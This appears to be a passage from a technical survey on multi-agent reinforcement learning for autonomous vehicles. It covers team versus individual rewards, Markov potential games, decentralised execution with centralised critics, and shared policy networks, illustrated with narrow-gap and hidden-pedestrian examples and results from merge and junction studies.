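Many papers on driving use the name Dec-POMDP, but not all of them have a team reward. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) does, with a single reward for all the vehicles on a highway, as do Han and colleagues and *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model*. COIN also calls its problem a Dec-POMDP, but it has a separate reward function for each vehicle, which by definition makes the problem a POSG. Conversely, *Hybrid Differential Reward* (2025) has almost the same model as Han and colleagues, with a changing set of agents and a joint reward, but calls it a partially observable Markov game.

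In *OPTIMA*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained 40 simulated cars to cross a four-way junction without traffic lights. Their Dec-POMDP defines a single reward function R, which combines terms for distance, speed and arrival with penalties for crashing or leaving the road. The training, however, adds penalties to each car's "local" reward. A car less than 5 metres behind another loses up to half a point, while the car in front loses nothing. Under a right-of-way rule, the car at fault in a collision receives double the penalty and the other car receives none.

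The right-of-way rule shows why the label matters. Two cars that each lose the normal penalty lose the same in total as one car that loses double. If the 40 cars really shared the sum of their rewards, the rule would change nothing at all, and it can only influence learning because each car has a reward of its own. In the experiments it had little effect by itself, with a crash count of 31.8 against 31.4 without it. The distance penalty reduced the count to 14.6, and both together to 12.6. (Crashed cars stay on the road in this simulation, so the same cars can collide repeatedly.)

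A reader can tell which theory applies to a driving paper from the reward used in the training update, but not reliably from the model's name.

### One function that tracks every change

Between the team and the general game there is a middle position, the Markov potential game. Each agent has its own reward, but there is one function Φ, the potential, that changes by the same amount as an agent's own return whenever that agent alone changes its policy:

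$$J_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

for every agent i, all policies $\pi_i$ and $\pi_i'$ of that agent, and all policies of the others. Yan and Liu require this from every starting state, and their Φ is the expected discounted sum of a function φ(s,a) of the state and joint action. If all the rewards are identical, the team value itself is a potential, so a team is a special case, as *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) points out.

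At the narrow gap, let each car earn 1 for going, and let both lose 11 if they collide:

| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 goes** | rewards −10 and −10, potential −9 | rewards 1 and 0, potential 1 |
| **Car 1 yields** | rewards 0 and 1, potential 1 | rewards 0 and 0, potential 0 |

The potential includes each car's gain from going, but the collision only once. If car 1 switches from yielding to going while car 2 goes, car 1's reward falls from 0 to −10 and the potential falls from 1 to −9, so both fall by 10. In the other three switches, the potential also changes by the same amount as the switching car's reward.

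Any joint policy that maximises Φ is a Nash equilibrium, because if an agent could gain by changing its own policy, that change would also raise Φ. A designer can therefore find an equilibrium among self-interested cars by training them as a team whose reward is φ, which is usually not the sum of the cars' rewards. For example, a manoeuvre might gain one car 3 points but add risk that takes 2 points each from it and a neighbour. The car's own reward and the potential both rise by 1, but the sum falls by 1. A car trained on the potential would make the manoeuvre, as a self-interested driver would, but one trained on the sum would not.

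Yan and Liu give three conditions that they say are sufficient for a Markov potential game:

- One part of a car's reward depends only on its own state and action, for example how well it keeps to a desired speed.
- The rest consists of terms for pairs of cars, and each pair's term is the same for both, $r_{ij}=r_{ji}$, as when a collision costs both the same.
- A car's next state depends only on its own present state and action.

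The potential then comes from

$$\phi(s,a)=\sum_i r_i^{\text{self}}(s_i,a_i)+\sum_{j<i} r_{ij}(s_i,s_j,a_i,a_j).$$

The proof compares how car i's reward and φ change when car i alone adopts a new policy. Its own term and the pair terms that involve it change. All of these are in its reward, and φ contains each of them once. The remaining terms in φ concern only other cars and stay the same as long as those cars drive exactly as before.

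A game can have a potential in every state and still not be a Markov potential game, as Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) showed in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*. Checking the rewards one state at a time is therefore not enough to show that a game is a Markov potential game.

### What the convergence guarantee covers

In gradient play, all agents repeatedly and simultaneously adjust their own policies in the direction that raises their own returns. In a general game this may never converge, because each adjustment changes what is best for the others. In a Markov potential game, the gradient of an agent's return with respect to its own policy equals that of the potential function Φ, so all the agents are improving the same function. Leonardos and colleagues proved that independent learners using gradient play in these games reach an approximate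 Nash equilibrium in a number of steps polynomial in the accuracy required.

*Gradient play in stochastic games* gives a bound on the number of steps that grows in proportion to

$$\frac{|S|\sum_i |A_i|}{\epsilon^2},$$

where ε is the most that any agent could still gain by changing alone. The abstract describes this as linear in the number of agents. However, |S| counts the joint states, and with only 100 possible states per car, nine cars have 10¹⁸ of them. The result also assumes that every agent observes the full state and stores its policy as a table of probabilities.

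Yan and Liu guarantee that training converges to a Nash equilibrium if it continues indefinitely. In a follow-up, *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies*, Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu (2026) say more cautiously that it reaches an approximate equilibrium under the conditions of the earlier theorem. Neither version guarantees a good equilibrium, so gradient play could settle on the one in which the ambulance waits.

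### The forced merge

Yan and Liu tested the approach on a merge in which a car on a ramp has to join a single lane of highway traffic. The nine agents are the merging car and its nearest neighbours in the lane, four ahead and four behind. Each agent controls its own acceleration. Two terms in its reward depend only on its own driving, and penalise departures from 15 metres per second and strong acceleration or braking. Two more terms apply to pairs of cars and have the same value for both cars. One penalises small or quickly closing gaps in the same lane, and the other penalises cars in different lanes that will reach the merging point at nearly the same time. One shared network controls all nine cars, and the training maximises the potential directly.

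For comparison, Yan and Liu trained a merging car alone, with the same reward, among cars that followed the IDM. They tested both policies in 500 simulated scenarios with three kinds of surrounding traffic. They also ran 100 scenarios based on recordings of human drivers on the I-80 motorway in California. The collision counts include fractions because they are averages over five training runs. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so a low value means a comfortable ride.

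| Surrounding traffic | Merging car | Collisions | Average speed (m/s) | Average smallest gap (m) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with the jointly trained policy | trained jointly | 0 of 500 | 11.0 | 40.7 | 0.25 |
| | trained alone | 0 of 500 | 12.0 | 30.2 | 11.2 |
| IDM cars | trained jointly | 0 of 500 | 5.7 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| | trained alone | 0 of 500 | 9.7 | 14.8 | 9.8 |
| Cars at constant speed | trained jointly | 15.4 of 500 | 1.8 | 25.8 | 0.04 |
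| | trained alone | 15.6 of 500 | 2.1 | 11.5 | 1.1 |
| Recorded human traffic | trained jointly | 0 of 100 | 7.1 | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| | trained alone | 3.6 of 100 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 4.1 |
| | recorded driver | 0 of 100 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 2.6 |

The clearest advantage of joint training is a smoother ride in every kind of traffic. Yan and Liu also credit it with fewer collisions, but in simulated traffic the two policies collide almost equally often. Among IDM cars, the jointly trained policy is much slower and leaves slightly less room. It has clearly fewer collisions only in the recorded traffic, where it had none in 100 scenarios, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

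The recorded drivers were faster than either policy. They also left smaller gaps and had more jerk than the jointly trained policy. Some of that jerk may be measurement noise, because it is calculated from measured positions and small errors grow each time a rate of change is computed.

These results support training the cars together. They provide little evidence that the potential itself helped, because Yan and Liu did not train nine cars with rewards that break the symmetry condition, and such cars might have done equally well.

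### How restrictive the conditions are

The condition on the next state is the most restrictive of the three. Yan and Liu note that their vehicle model satisfies it, since a car's next position follows from its own position, speed and controls. This is physically correct until two cars touch. But a car's path also depends on its policy, and their definition allows a policy to use the positions of all the cars. If car 2 brakes whenever car 1 cuts in, a change in car 1's policy alters how car 2 drives, and so changes the terms that should have stayed the same.

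A small example shows that choosing a different potential would not help. Let each car's reward depend only on its own motion. Car 1 can cut in or hang back. Car 2 can use a policy that brakes when someone cuts in, which costs it 4 points each time, or a policy that never brakes. Start with car 1 hanging back and car 2 on the braking policy, and change one policy at a time:

1. Car 1 starts cutting in, which changes its reward by some amount g.
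2. Car 2 switches to never braking and gains 4.
3. Car 1 goes back to hanging back, which changes its reward by −g.
4. Car 2 returns to the braking policy, which costs nothing because nobody is cutting in.

Both policies are now the same as at the start, so the changes in any potential would have to add up to 0. The four changes add up to 4, so no potential exists. Penalising both cars by c for a collision does not change this total, because c is subtracted in step 2 and added back in step 3.

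The three conditions are therefore sufficient only if each car's policy also ignores the other cars. The network in the merge experiment takes as input the distance and relative speed of the cars directly ahead and behind, so the convergence theorem does not cover it. The network's good results are experimental evidence and do not follow from the theory.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles*, make the extra restriction explicit. In their model, a vehicle's policy depends only on its own state and the time. The vehicles can still avoid each other, because training adjusts all their paths together, but none can respond if a neighbour brakes unexpectedly. In return, Hu and colleagues can relax the symmetry condition. They let $\lambda_{ij}$ be the weight that vehicle i's cost places on being close to vehicle j, and K a function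 that describes how the cost depends on distance. Over a drive of length T, a potential then tracks each vehicle's own cost to within an error

$$\alpha\le T\,\max|K|\,\max_i\sum_{j\neq i}|\lambda_{ij}-\lambda_{ji}|.$$

If a motorcyclist gives closeness to a lorry a weight of 3 and the lorry driver gives it a weight of 1, then with T = 10 and K at most 1 the error could be as large as 20. Multiplying the lorry's whole cost by 3 removes this error, because it makes the weights equal without changing which policy is best for the lorry. With three or more vehicles, such rescaling works only if the product of the weights around every loop of vehicles is the same in both directions. It never works if the relation is one-sided, as when a driver on a side road has to mind the drivers on the main road but they ignore the side road. Priority rules are often one-sided, and so are both of the penalties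 that Du and colleagues added.

Hu and colleagues prove that, when the weights are symmetric and all costs are non-negative, the equilibrium they select has a total cost at most twice that of full cooperation. The factor of two arises because each interaction appears once in the potential but twice in the total cost, once for each vehicle.

Liu, Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Markov Population Potential Game*, also consider the usual conditions too restrictive for transport in general. They study large populations of identical travellers, such as drivers choosing routes, and find that their reward condition often holds in transport but their transition condition generally does not. When only the reward condition holds, they can still find an approximate equilibrium by optimising a single function, and they bound the error. They also cite a result that every Markov game with finitely many states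 and actions has an approximate potential, although the error may be arbitrarily large.

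## Decentralised execution: what each vehicle may know when it acts

Under decentralised execution, each vehicle chooses its actions from what it has observed itself, and no central controller tells it what to do. This is a condition on the policies, so it can hold whether the vehicles share one reward or each have their own. Yan, Kreidieh and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a factorisation of the joint policy:

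$$\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i).$$

(This is Zhongxia Yan, not the Yan of the merge experiment.) The left side is the probability of the joint action a in state s. The right side has one factor per vehicle, each conditioned only on that vehicle's own observation. If the policy has a memory, the vehicle's history replaces $o_i$.

The product also means that the vehicles choose independently given their observations. A central controller could toss one coin to decide which of two cars goes first at the narrow gap. If each car tosses its own coin, both go at once a quarter of the time. A traffic light avoids this without violating the condition, because it is part of both drivers' observations.

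The factorisation makes the policy much smaller. Suppose 30 cars each choose between accelerating, holding their speed and braking. A central policy that gives every joint action its own probability needs $3^{30}$ of them, about 206 trillion. Separate policies need three per car, or 90 in all. If all the cars use the same network, their number can also change from one second to the next, since the program just runs the network once more when a car arrives. The training update splits up in the same way, because the logarithm of a product is a sum:

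$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid o_i).$$

Each term needs only one car's observation and action. Finding the best joint policy is still as hard as the complexity results imply, but the program no longer has to handle an exponentially long list of actions at every step.

### A pedestrian that only one car can see

The drawback of factorising is that a car's action cannot depend on something only another car sees. Suppose two cars approach a crossing in neighbouring lanes. The front car has a clear view but hides part of the crossing from the rear car, and a pedestrian is in the hidden part with probability 0.1. The rear car receives a reward of 1 for passing if the road is clear, −20 for passing if it is not, and 0 for waiting.

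A controller with both cars' views would send the rear car through whenever the road is clear, for an average reward of 0.9. With only its own view, the rear car must act the same way whether or not the road is clear. Passing would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so its best choice is to wait, for a reward of 0. The team loses 0.9 on average even though one of its cars can see whether the road is clear.

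Now suppose the front car brakes if and only if it sees the pedestrian, and the rear car can see it brake. The rear car passes if the front car keeps going and waits if it brakes, which recovers the 0.9, minus any loss from delay. If the rear car hangs back for a second to watch and passing then earns only 0.8, the average is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The signal's value depends on how well the front car drives. If the front car overlooks the pedestrian in a fraction m of cases and never brakes for anything else, the rear car gets an average reward of 0.9 − 2m by trusting the signal. At m = 0.1 this is 0.7, and above m = 0.45 the rear car does better to ignore the signal and wait. Braking for other reasons does less harm, since it only makes the rear car wait unnecessarily.

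This is implicit communication. The cars have no message channel, and the factorisation still holds because the rear car responds to something in its own observation. The braking carries information only because the front car's policy links it to the pedestrian, and training can shape that policy. Suppose the front car could safely drive on, so that braking would incur a penalty of c and serve only to warn the rear car. Under a team reward, braking for the pedestrian gives an average of 0.9 − 0.1c instead of 0, which is worthwhile for any c below 9. With its own separate reward, the front car would take the penalty and gain nothing from the warning, so it would learn to drive on.

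The rear car may also need memory. If the front car brakes briefly and then rolls on, its brake lights are off by the time the rear car must decide. A policy that uses only the latest observation cannot distinguish this from a clear road, so its average falls back to 0, compared with 0.9 for a policy that remembers the braking.

Researchers have built this kind of inference into automated cars. For *People as Sensors* (2017), they recorded people driving in a simulator, modelled how drivers act around pedestrians, and used another driver's actions to infer whether a hidden pedestrian was there. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021) extends the method to evidence from several drivers at once. *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception* (2019) compares a planner that uses such inference with two others in a simulated crossing much like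 the one above. The conservative planner slowed down even when the human driver alongside did not, and the aggressive one ignored the hidden area. These methods all interpret human drivers and treat their habits as given. When the front car is itself learning, the meaning of its braking can change during training.

### What simulators let a car observe

The simulator determines whether a policy has to learn any of this. If each car receives a list of everything within a certain distance, the rear car's list includes the pedestrian, so the car has nothing to infer. Camera images do hide the pedestrian, but rendering them for every car is slow.

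In a third approach, *Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022), a two-dimensional simulator, gives each driver a cone of vision 120 degrees wide and 80 metres long. An object in the cone counts as visible if at least one straight line from the driver reaches it without passing through another road user. Drivers can turn their heads by up to 90 degrees to check a blind spot, so the policy must also learn where to look. The simulator runs at more than 2,000 steps per second because it computes visibility from geometry instead of rendering images. The paper compares it with twelve other driving simulators and finds none that can list the visible objects without rendering images.

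The model of vision is too strict in some ways. Vehicles are flat rectangles, so nobody can see over a low bonnet, and at high speed human drivers look further ahead than 80 metres. (Stop signs are exempt from the occlusion rule because they stand above the traffic.)

The policy that Vinitsky and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning has a recurrent layer that carries 256 numbers from each step to the next as memory. A second policy, trained to imitate recorded human drivers, receives the current observation and the previous four. At ten observations per second, these span 0.4 seconds, so the policy could not use an observation of a car braking half a second ago.

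A single network drove all the controlled vehicles. After three billion steps of reinforcement learning, 71.7 per cent of the vehicles reached their goals in 200 test scenes, and 20.3 per cent collided with another vehicle or the edge of the road. With imitation learning, 25.3 per cent reached their goals and 38.2 per cent collided. Replaying the human drivers' recordings produces a collision rate of 4.9 per cent, so some of the collisions probably come from errors in the data. The policy trained by reinforcement learning failed more often when a vehicle's path crossed several others. Measuring how much the restricted view contributes to these failures would require a comparison with the same network trained with an unobstructed view.

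### Training with more information than the cars will have

The rules of the Nocturne benchmark allow vehicles to share information during training, such as where each is going, but not during the test. This is the idea of centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). A simulator contains the full state anyway, and using it in training does no harm as long as the finished policies can manage without it. Usually the extra information goes to the critic:

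1. The cars drive in the simulator, each choosing actions from its own history. The program records these histories, the actions, the rewards and the full state, including any hidden pedestrian.
2. The program trains the critic to predict future reward from the full state.
3. It estimates advantages from these predictions and updates each car's policy as usual. The policy's input is still only the car's own history.
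4. After enough rounds of this, the program discards the critic, because driving requires only the policies.

Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a state-based critic is appealing because the state is often more concise than a history and its value is usually easier to learn. A critic whose input includes the pedestrian can predict an outcome that seems random from the rear car's observations alone.

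### When the critic knows too much

A critic that receives only the state has no input showing what a car has found out, so it can score the car's actions as if the car had information it lacks. For example, the rear car could have one more decision to make, one second before the crossing. It can check a side camera, which reduces the reward by 0.1 and reveals whether the pedestrian is there, or skip the check. It passes only if it has checked and the road is clear, and otherwise it waits. Checking is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and skipping is worth 0.

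Suppose that early in training the car checks half of the time, and that the state describes the road but does not record whether the car has checked. When the road is clear, half of the critic's examples come from cars that checked and earned 1, and half from cars that skipped and earned 0, so it learns to predict 0.5. When the pedestrian is there, it predicts 0. On average it predicts 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 after the first second, whatever the car did in that second:

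| First action | True value | Score with a critic that receives only the state | Score with a critic that also receives the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 0.8 | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Skip | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

The state-only critic scores skipping the check higher than making it, by exactly the amount the check subtracts from the reward. As the car learns to check less often, both scores fall but the gap between them remains, so training would eliminate checking, even though it is the best action.

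This error occurs when the critic's prediction replaces the rewards still to come, as in the one-step estimates described earlier. If the program instead waits for the full return and only subtracts the critic's prediction from it, the average update is still correct, because a car with a given history chooses the same way whatever the hidden part of the state is. The error also shrinks if looking changes the state the critic receives, as when a car edges forward to see and so changes its position.

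Lyu and colleagues prove that a state-only critic can bias the policy gradient in this way, and illustrate it with a standard test problem. Two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Listening reduces the team's reward by 2, and each agent hears the tiger behind the correct door with 85 per cent probability. The agents listen twice, and then each opens the door that seems safer. If both have heard the tiger on the left twice, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 19.93. But a state-only critic gives listening the same value, −18.175, whatever the agents have heard, even when they are almost certain where the tiger is.

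The remedy is to give the critic the history as well as the state. In this case the true value of a joint action a after the joint history h is the average of the critic's values over the states that h leaves possible,

$$Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s\mid h}\big[Q(h,s,a)\big],$$

so the updates are correct on average. The corresponding equation with Q(s,a) on the right does not hold in general. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) also recommends this remedy, and notes that hand-picking the relevant parts of the history and state can work best of all, since the critic then does not have to learn what to ignore.

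*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) shows that the critic's extra information can be any signal that depends on the state without biasing the gradient, and that well-chosen signals can match or outperform the full state. At the crossing, it might be enough to tell the critic whether the pedestrian is there. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) offers a theoretical argument that extra information speeds up learning, but only for linear models, which are much simpler than the networks that drive cars.

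Even an unbiased central critic does not help the cars learn to cooperate better, at least in theory. In the narrow gap with the team reward, if car 2 goes half of the time, a critic that sees only car 1's action estimates the value of going at −4.5 on average. A central critic that also sees car 2's action gives −10 or 1, which also average −4.5. Lyu and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected gradient is the same with both kinds of critic, and that it has at least as much variance with the central one. In a small game where the best pair of actions gave 11 but a mismatch could give −30, agents with either kind of critic learned a safe pair worth 5, whereas a central controller learned the pair worth 11.

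These theorems assume that the critic's predictions are already accurate, but in practice the critic has to learn them, and central critics have an advantage in learning. State-only critics performed best in most of the scenarios that Lyu and colleagues tried from the video game StarCraft. Units there observe everything within a certain radius, and what lies beyond it rarely matters, so hidden information causes few errors in the critic's predictions. For an unfamiliar task, Lyu and colleagues recommend a critic with both state and history. Simulators that list all nearby vehicles resemble the StarCraft case, so a state-only critic will probably do well in them but cause more trouble once vehicles can hide pedestrians.

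### Smoothing traffic with a few automated cars

Two studies of mixed traffic are the clearest applications of the Dec-POMDP. *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections* (Yan and Wu, 2021) simulates junctions without traffic lights, where all vehicles drive straight on. The simulated human drivers follow the IDM. The automated cars share one reward, the number of vehicles that leave the network minus five times the number of collisions. Each car observes the speed and distance of selected vehicles near its junction and chooses between accelerating, coasting and braking.

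Yan and Wu tested five shares of automated cars on a road with two junctions in a row, under 16 combinations of traffic volume. They compared the results with traffic lights that had no yellow phase and the best fixed timing for each combination. The automated cars came close to this optimum when they made up 33 to 50 per cent of the traffic, and did best at 33 per cent. They let vehicles through in groups, much as a traffic light would, although the reward had no term for grouping. At a single junction with traffic from all four directions, 50 per cent worked clearly better than 33. Policies trained on two junctions also outperformed the ordinary signal and priority schemes on a grid of nine junctions without further training, but they fell further short of the optimum.

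With 10 per cent of cars automated, there may be only three automated cars in the network at a time, too few to control a junction. Throughput also fell when every car was automated, which is more surprising. Yan and Wu attribute this to the difficulty of training about 30 cars to coordinate. This is plausible, because a fully automated fleet could let most of its cars drive much like the human ones. However, the automated cars had weaker acceleration and brakes, so they could not copy human driving exactly, and this may explain part of the loss.

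Yan and colleagues extended the approach to six traffic systems:

| System | Automated vehicles | Team objective | What the automated vehicles learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road, 22 vehicles | one | average speed | to hold a steady speed, which removes stop-and-go waves |
| Two-lane ring, 44 vehicles | one | average speed | to do the same, and to flash the turn signal at the other lane |
| Figure of eight, 14 vehicles | one | average speed | to gather the others behind it and lead them through the crossing |
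| Motorway narrowing from four lanes to one | 20% | throughput | to let vehicles through in groups |
| Motorway with a ramp | 10% of motorway traffic | throughput | to hold traffic back before the merge so that it merges faster |
| Junction without lights | 33% | throughput | to act like a traffic light |

The gains over traffic with only simulated human drivers were typically 15 to 60 per cent. Only the last three systems are true multi-agent problems, because one automated car among drivers with fixed habits is a POMDP.

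Yan and colleagues also turned the learned behaviour into simple rules. When 2,600 vehicles per hour try to enter the narrowing motorway, 1,476 get through with human drivers alone and 1,787 with the rule for that road, an increase of 21 per cent. With different settings for the human drivers, the increase ranged from about 10 to 27 per cent. The learned policy performed about as well as the rule at most traffic volumes, even though only the rule could use the exact volume.

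The turn signal on the two-lane ring is a case of implicit communication. When the car's reward was the average speed of all vehicles, it learned to flash its signal without changing lanes, which slowed the cars in the other lane at the right moments and smoothed out their waves. When its reward was its own speed, it still flashed the signal but smoothed only its own lane. However, this behaviour exploits a flaw in how the simulated drivers react to turn signals.

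Neither study used a critic. Yan and Wu still describe their method as CTDE, because training pools every car's experience and uses a reward computed from the whole network. Yan and colleagues argue that in traffic a critic would probably need the entire state, which is awkward to encode when the number of vehicles varies.

The results show that policies with separate inputs can coordinate traffic, but these inputs include information that a real car might not have. Yan and colleagues assume ideal communication between vehicles, and at the junctions each car receives data about vehicles on the other roads, whether or not it could see them. Safety is also hard to judge from the later study because the simulator prevents most collisions. Yan and Wu add that real drivers would probably change their behaviour if automated cars began to direct them through junctions.

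### Two cars in one lane

In *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*, Killing, Villaflor and Dolan (2021) simulated two cars that cannot communicate and that each have their own interests. The cars approach from opposite ends of a residential street that parked cars have narrowed to a single lane, and one has to pull into a space between the parked cars. Each moving car can follow the lane, pull over or stop, and makes a new decision every 0.2 to 0.3 seconds at moments the other cannot predict.

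While the cars are close to each other, car i's reward for progress is proportional to

$$(1-c_i)\,v_i+c_i\,v_j,$$

where $v_i$ is its own speed, $v_j$ is the other car's, and $c_i$ is its cooperativeness, between 0 and 0.5. At 0 the car cares only about its own progress, and at 0.5 it cares equally about both. Each car knows its own cooperativeness but not the other's. Killing and colleagues call this a Dec-POMDP, but with separate rewards it is a POSG.

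During training, the critic receives a car's own observation and the other car's cooperativeness, steering angle and acceleration. The policy receives only the car's own observation, which includes distance and speed measurements from simulated sensors. The policy therefore has to infer from the other car's movements whether that car is about to give way.

| Method | Successful passages |
|---|---|
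| Rule: pull over when the other car is within 90 metres | 89.10% |
| Rule: head for the furthest gap the car can safely reach | 96.40% |
| Independent learning, two versions | 97.11% and 97.30% |
| Learning with the better-informed critic | 99.09% |

Failures fell from about 2.8 per cent to 0.9 per cent with the informed critic. The critic may not explain the whole drop, because the method also changes each policy more gradually than the independent learners do, which makes the other car easier to anticipate.

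The two rule-based drivers failed mostly in nearly symmetrical situations, where both cars had the same options and made the same choice. The learned policies could resolve these situations even when the same network with the same cooperativeness drove both cars. Killing and colleagues assume that the policies pick up small differences in how the other car moves, but did not test this by withholding those details. Pairs of policies from separate training runs succeeded almost as often, in 99.05 per cent of cases, but all had learned with the same method and form of reward.

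## What a shared policy network assumes

The two cars in that narrow lane could resolve a near-tie even when copies of one network drove them both. Many of the systems described so far work this way. They train a single network and put a copy of it in every learning car, which researchers call parameter sharing. In symbols,

$$\pi_i(a\mid o_i)=\pi_\theta(a\mid o_i)\quad\text{for every car } i,$$

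with one set of parameters θ for all.

The idea of sharing one policy among agents goes back to Tan (1993). Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to deep networks. They train one policy on all the agents' experience, and the agents can still behave differently because each receives different observations. In one of their tasks, eight pursuers chase evaders on a grid, and it takes four pursuers to surround one evader. The shared policy learned to split larger groups of pursuers into teams of four. Chu and Ye (2017), in *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a similar method, with versions that also share all or part of the critic. *Parameter Sharing Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Multi Agent Driving Behaviors* (2018) applied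 the method to driving.

A shared policy network gives two cars with the same observation the same probability for every action. Cars with different observations can still act differently. For example, a car behind a braking lorry slows down while one on an empty road speeds up. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) contrasts parameter sharing with SEAC, which shares experience instead. In SEAC, every agent keeps its own network but also learns from what the others have recorded, so the networks can end up different.

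### The shared update

With separate networks, the team's return J depends on n sets of parameters, and each network follows its own gradient. Sharing sets them all equal to θ, and the chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}J\,\Big|_{\theta_1=\dots=\theta_n=\theta}
=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t \hat A_i^t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i^t\mid o_i^t)\Big].$$

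Each training step moves the shared network's parameters in the direction of the sum of the updates that each car's experience would have produced in a separate network. Updates in the same direction add up, and opposite updates cancel.

In practice, training pools the experience of all agents without tracking which agent produced it. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) trains one policy for simulated vehicles and pedestrians in this way. Each item of experience consists of an observation, an action and a reward, and the update averages over all the items. Forty cars that drive for 100 seconds at one decision per second supply 4,000 items to one network, whereas separate networks would get 100 each. Cars in the same jam have similar experiences, so the 4,000 items are less informative than 4,000 independent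 ones, but the gain is still large.

The benefit of sharing a network is largest when success is rare. Christianos and colleagues simulated warehouse robots that earn a reward only for delivering a requested shelf of the right colour. With 16 robots, separate networks scored 0.33, while one shared network that also received each robot's index scored 21.3. Robots with separate networks learn nothing from each other's lucky deliveries, whereas robots that share a network can all learn from a single one.

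Sharing also saves computation. The simulator can stack all the cars' observations into one table and run the network on it once. Konstantinidis and colleagues argue that the driving policy, not the simulator, is often the bottleneck, and they save more computation by avoiding repeated work on the map. Encoding the map again from each car's viewpoint at every step takes a million encodings for 50 cars, 200 map elements and 100 steps. Their network encodes each element once, in that element's own coordinates, and reuses the result, so it needs only 200.

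A final benefit is that one network can drive any number of cars. Christianos and colleagues could not train 200 separate networks for 200 agents. The training software may still require a fixed number of cars. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning-based Control in a Yield-sign Controlled Intersection* (Gujgiczer and Szabó, 2026) shares one network among four cars and feeds it zeros in place of any car that has crashed or arrived.

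### What has to be true of the traffic

These gains depend on four assumptions:

- The agents are interchangeable.
- Their observations and actions have compatible formats.
- One network can learn every role that the traffic requires.
- Where two cars must behave differently, their observations differ.

The usual definition of interchangeable agents is strict. *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) calls agents homogeneous if they have identical action spaces, observation spaces and reward functions, and if permuting their actions makes no difference to what happens next. As explained earlier, cars in traffic fail this test, but a weaker condition is enough for a shared network. Nothing should change when two cars swap places completely, each taking over the other's position, speed, destination and everything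 else that affects its driving. Two identical hatchbacks meet this condition, but a hatchback and a loaded lorry do not, because the same brake pressure slows them differently.

The remedy is conditioning, which means giving the network the differences between road users as extra inputs. Konstantinidis and colleagues describe every road user by its length and width, its speed, the current speed limit and a marker for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The network can then learn one braking rule that depends on size, and apply it to a van whose length falls between those in its training data. Drivers' preferences can also be inputs, such as the cooperativeness that Killing and colleagues gave each car. The self-play systems Gigaflow and TerraZero, described later, use conditioning heavily. However, conditioning covers only the differences the designer includes. A lorry's load can't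 be inferred from its length, so if load isn't an input, the network has to brake as if the lorry were average.

Differences in action and observation formats cause less trouble. In *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) call the need for identical action spaces an obvious drawback of sharing. Terry and colleagues use padding to handle such differences. They give the network as many outputs as the agent with the most actions needs, and agents with fewer actions ignore the rest. They also add zeros to the end of shorter observations. Driving often needs no padding. In the simulation by Konstantinidis and colleagues, the network always outputs two numbers, which are acceleration and steering angle for a vehicle, and acceleration and turning rate for a pedestrian. A separate motion model converts these into movement.

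The other two assumptions are more serious. Whether observations differ where they must is easiest to see at the gap between the parked vans.

### The price of symmetry at the narrow gap

Suppose the two cars at the gap receive exactly the same observation, and keep the earlier team reward (1 if one car goes, 0 if neither does, −10 if both do). If car 1 goes with probability $p_1$ and car 2 with probability $p_2$, the average reward is

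$$V=p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)-10\,p_1p_2=p_1+p_2-12\,p_1p_2.$$

With separate policies, the planner sets one probability to 1 and the other to 0, and the team earns 1. A shared network makes them equal, so the value becomes

$$V(p)=2p-12p^2.$$

Its slope, 2 − 24p, is zero at p = 1/12, where the value is also 1/12. The best shared policy therefore achieves one twelfth of the value that assigned roles would. Under this policy, neither car moves in 84 per cent of encounters, one car gets through in 15 per cent, and the cars crash in 0.7 per cent.

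The policy that always yields earns 0, and the one that always goes earns −10, so the best shared policy has to be random. The earlier argument that a planner can ignore randomised policies no longer holds, because it depends on the planner being free to choose a different policy for each car.

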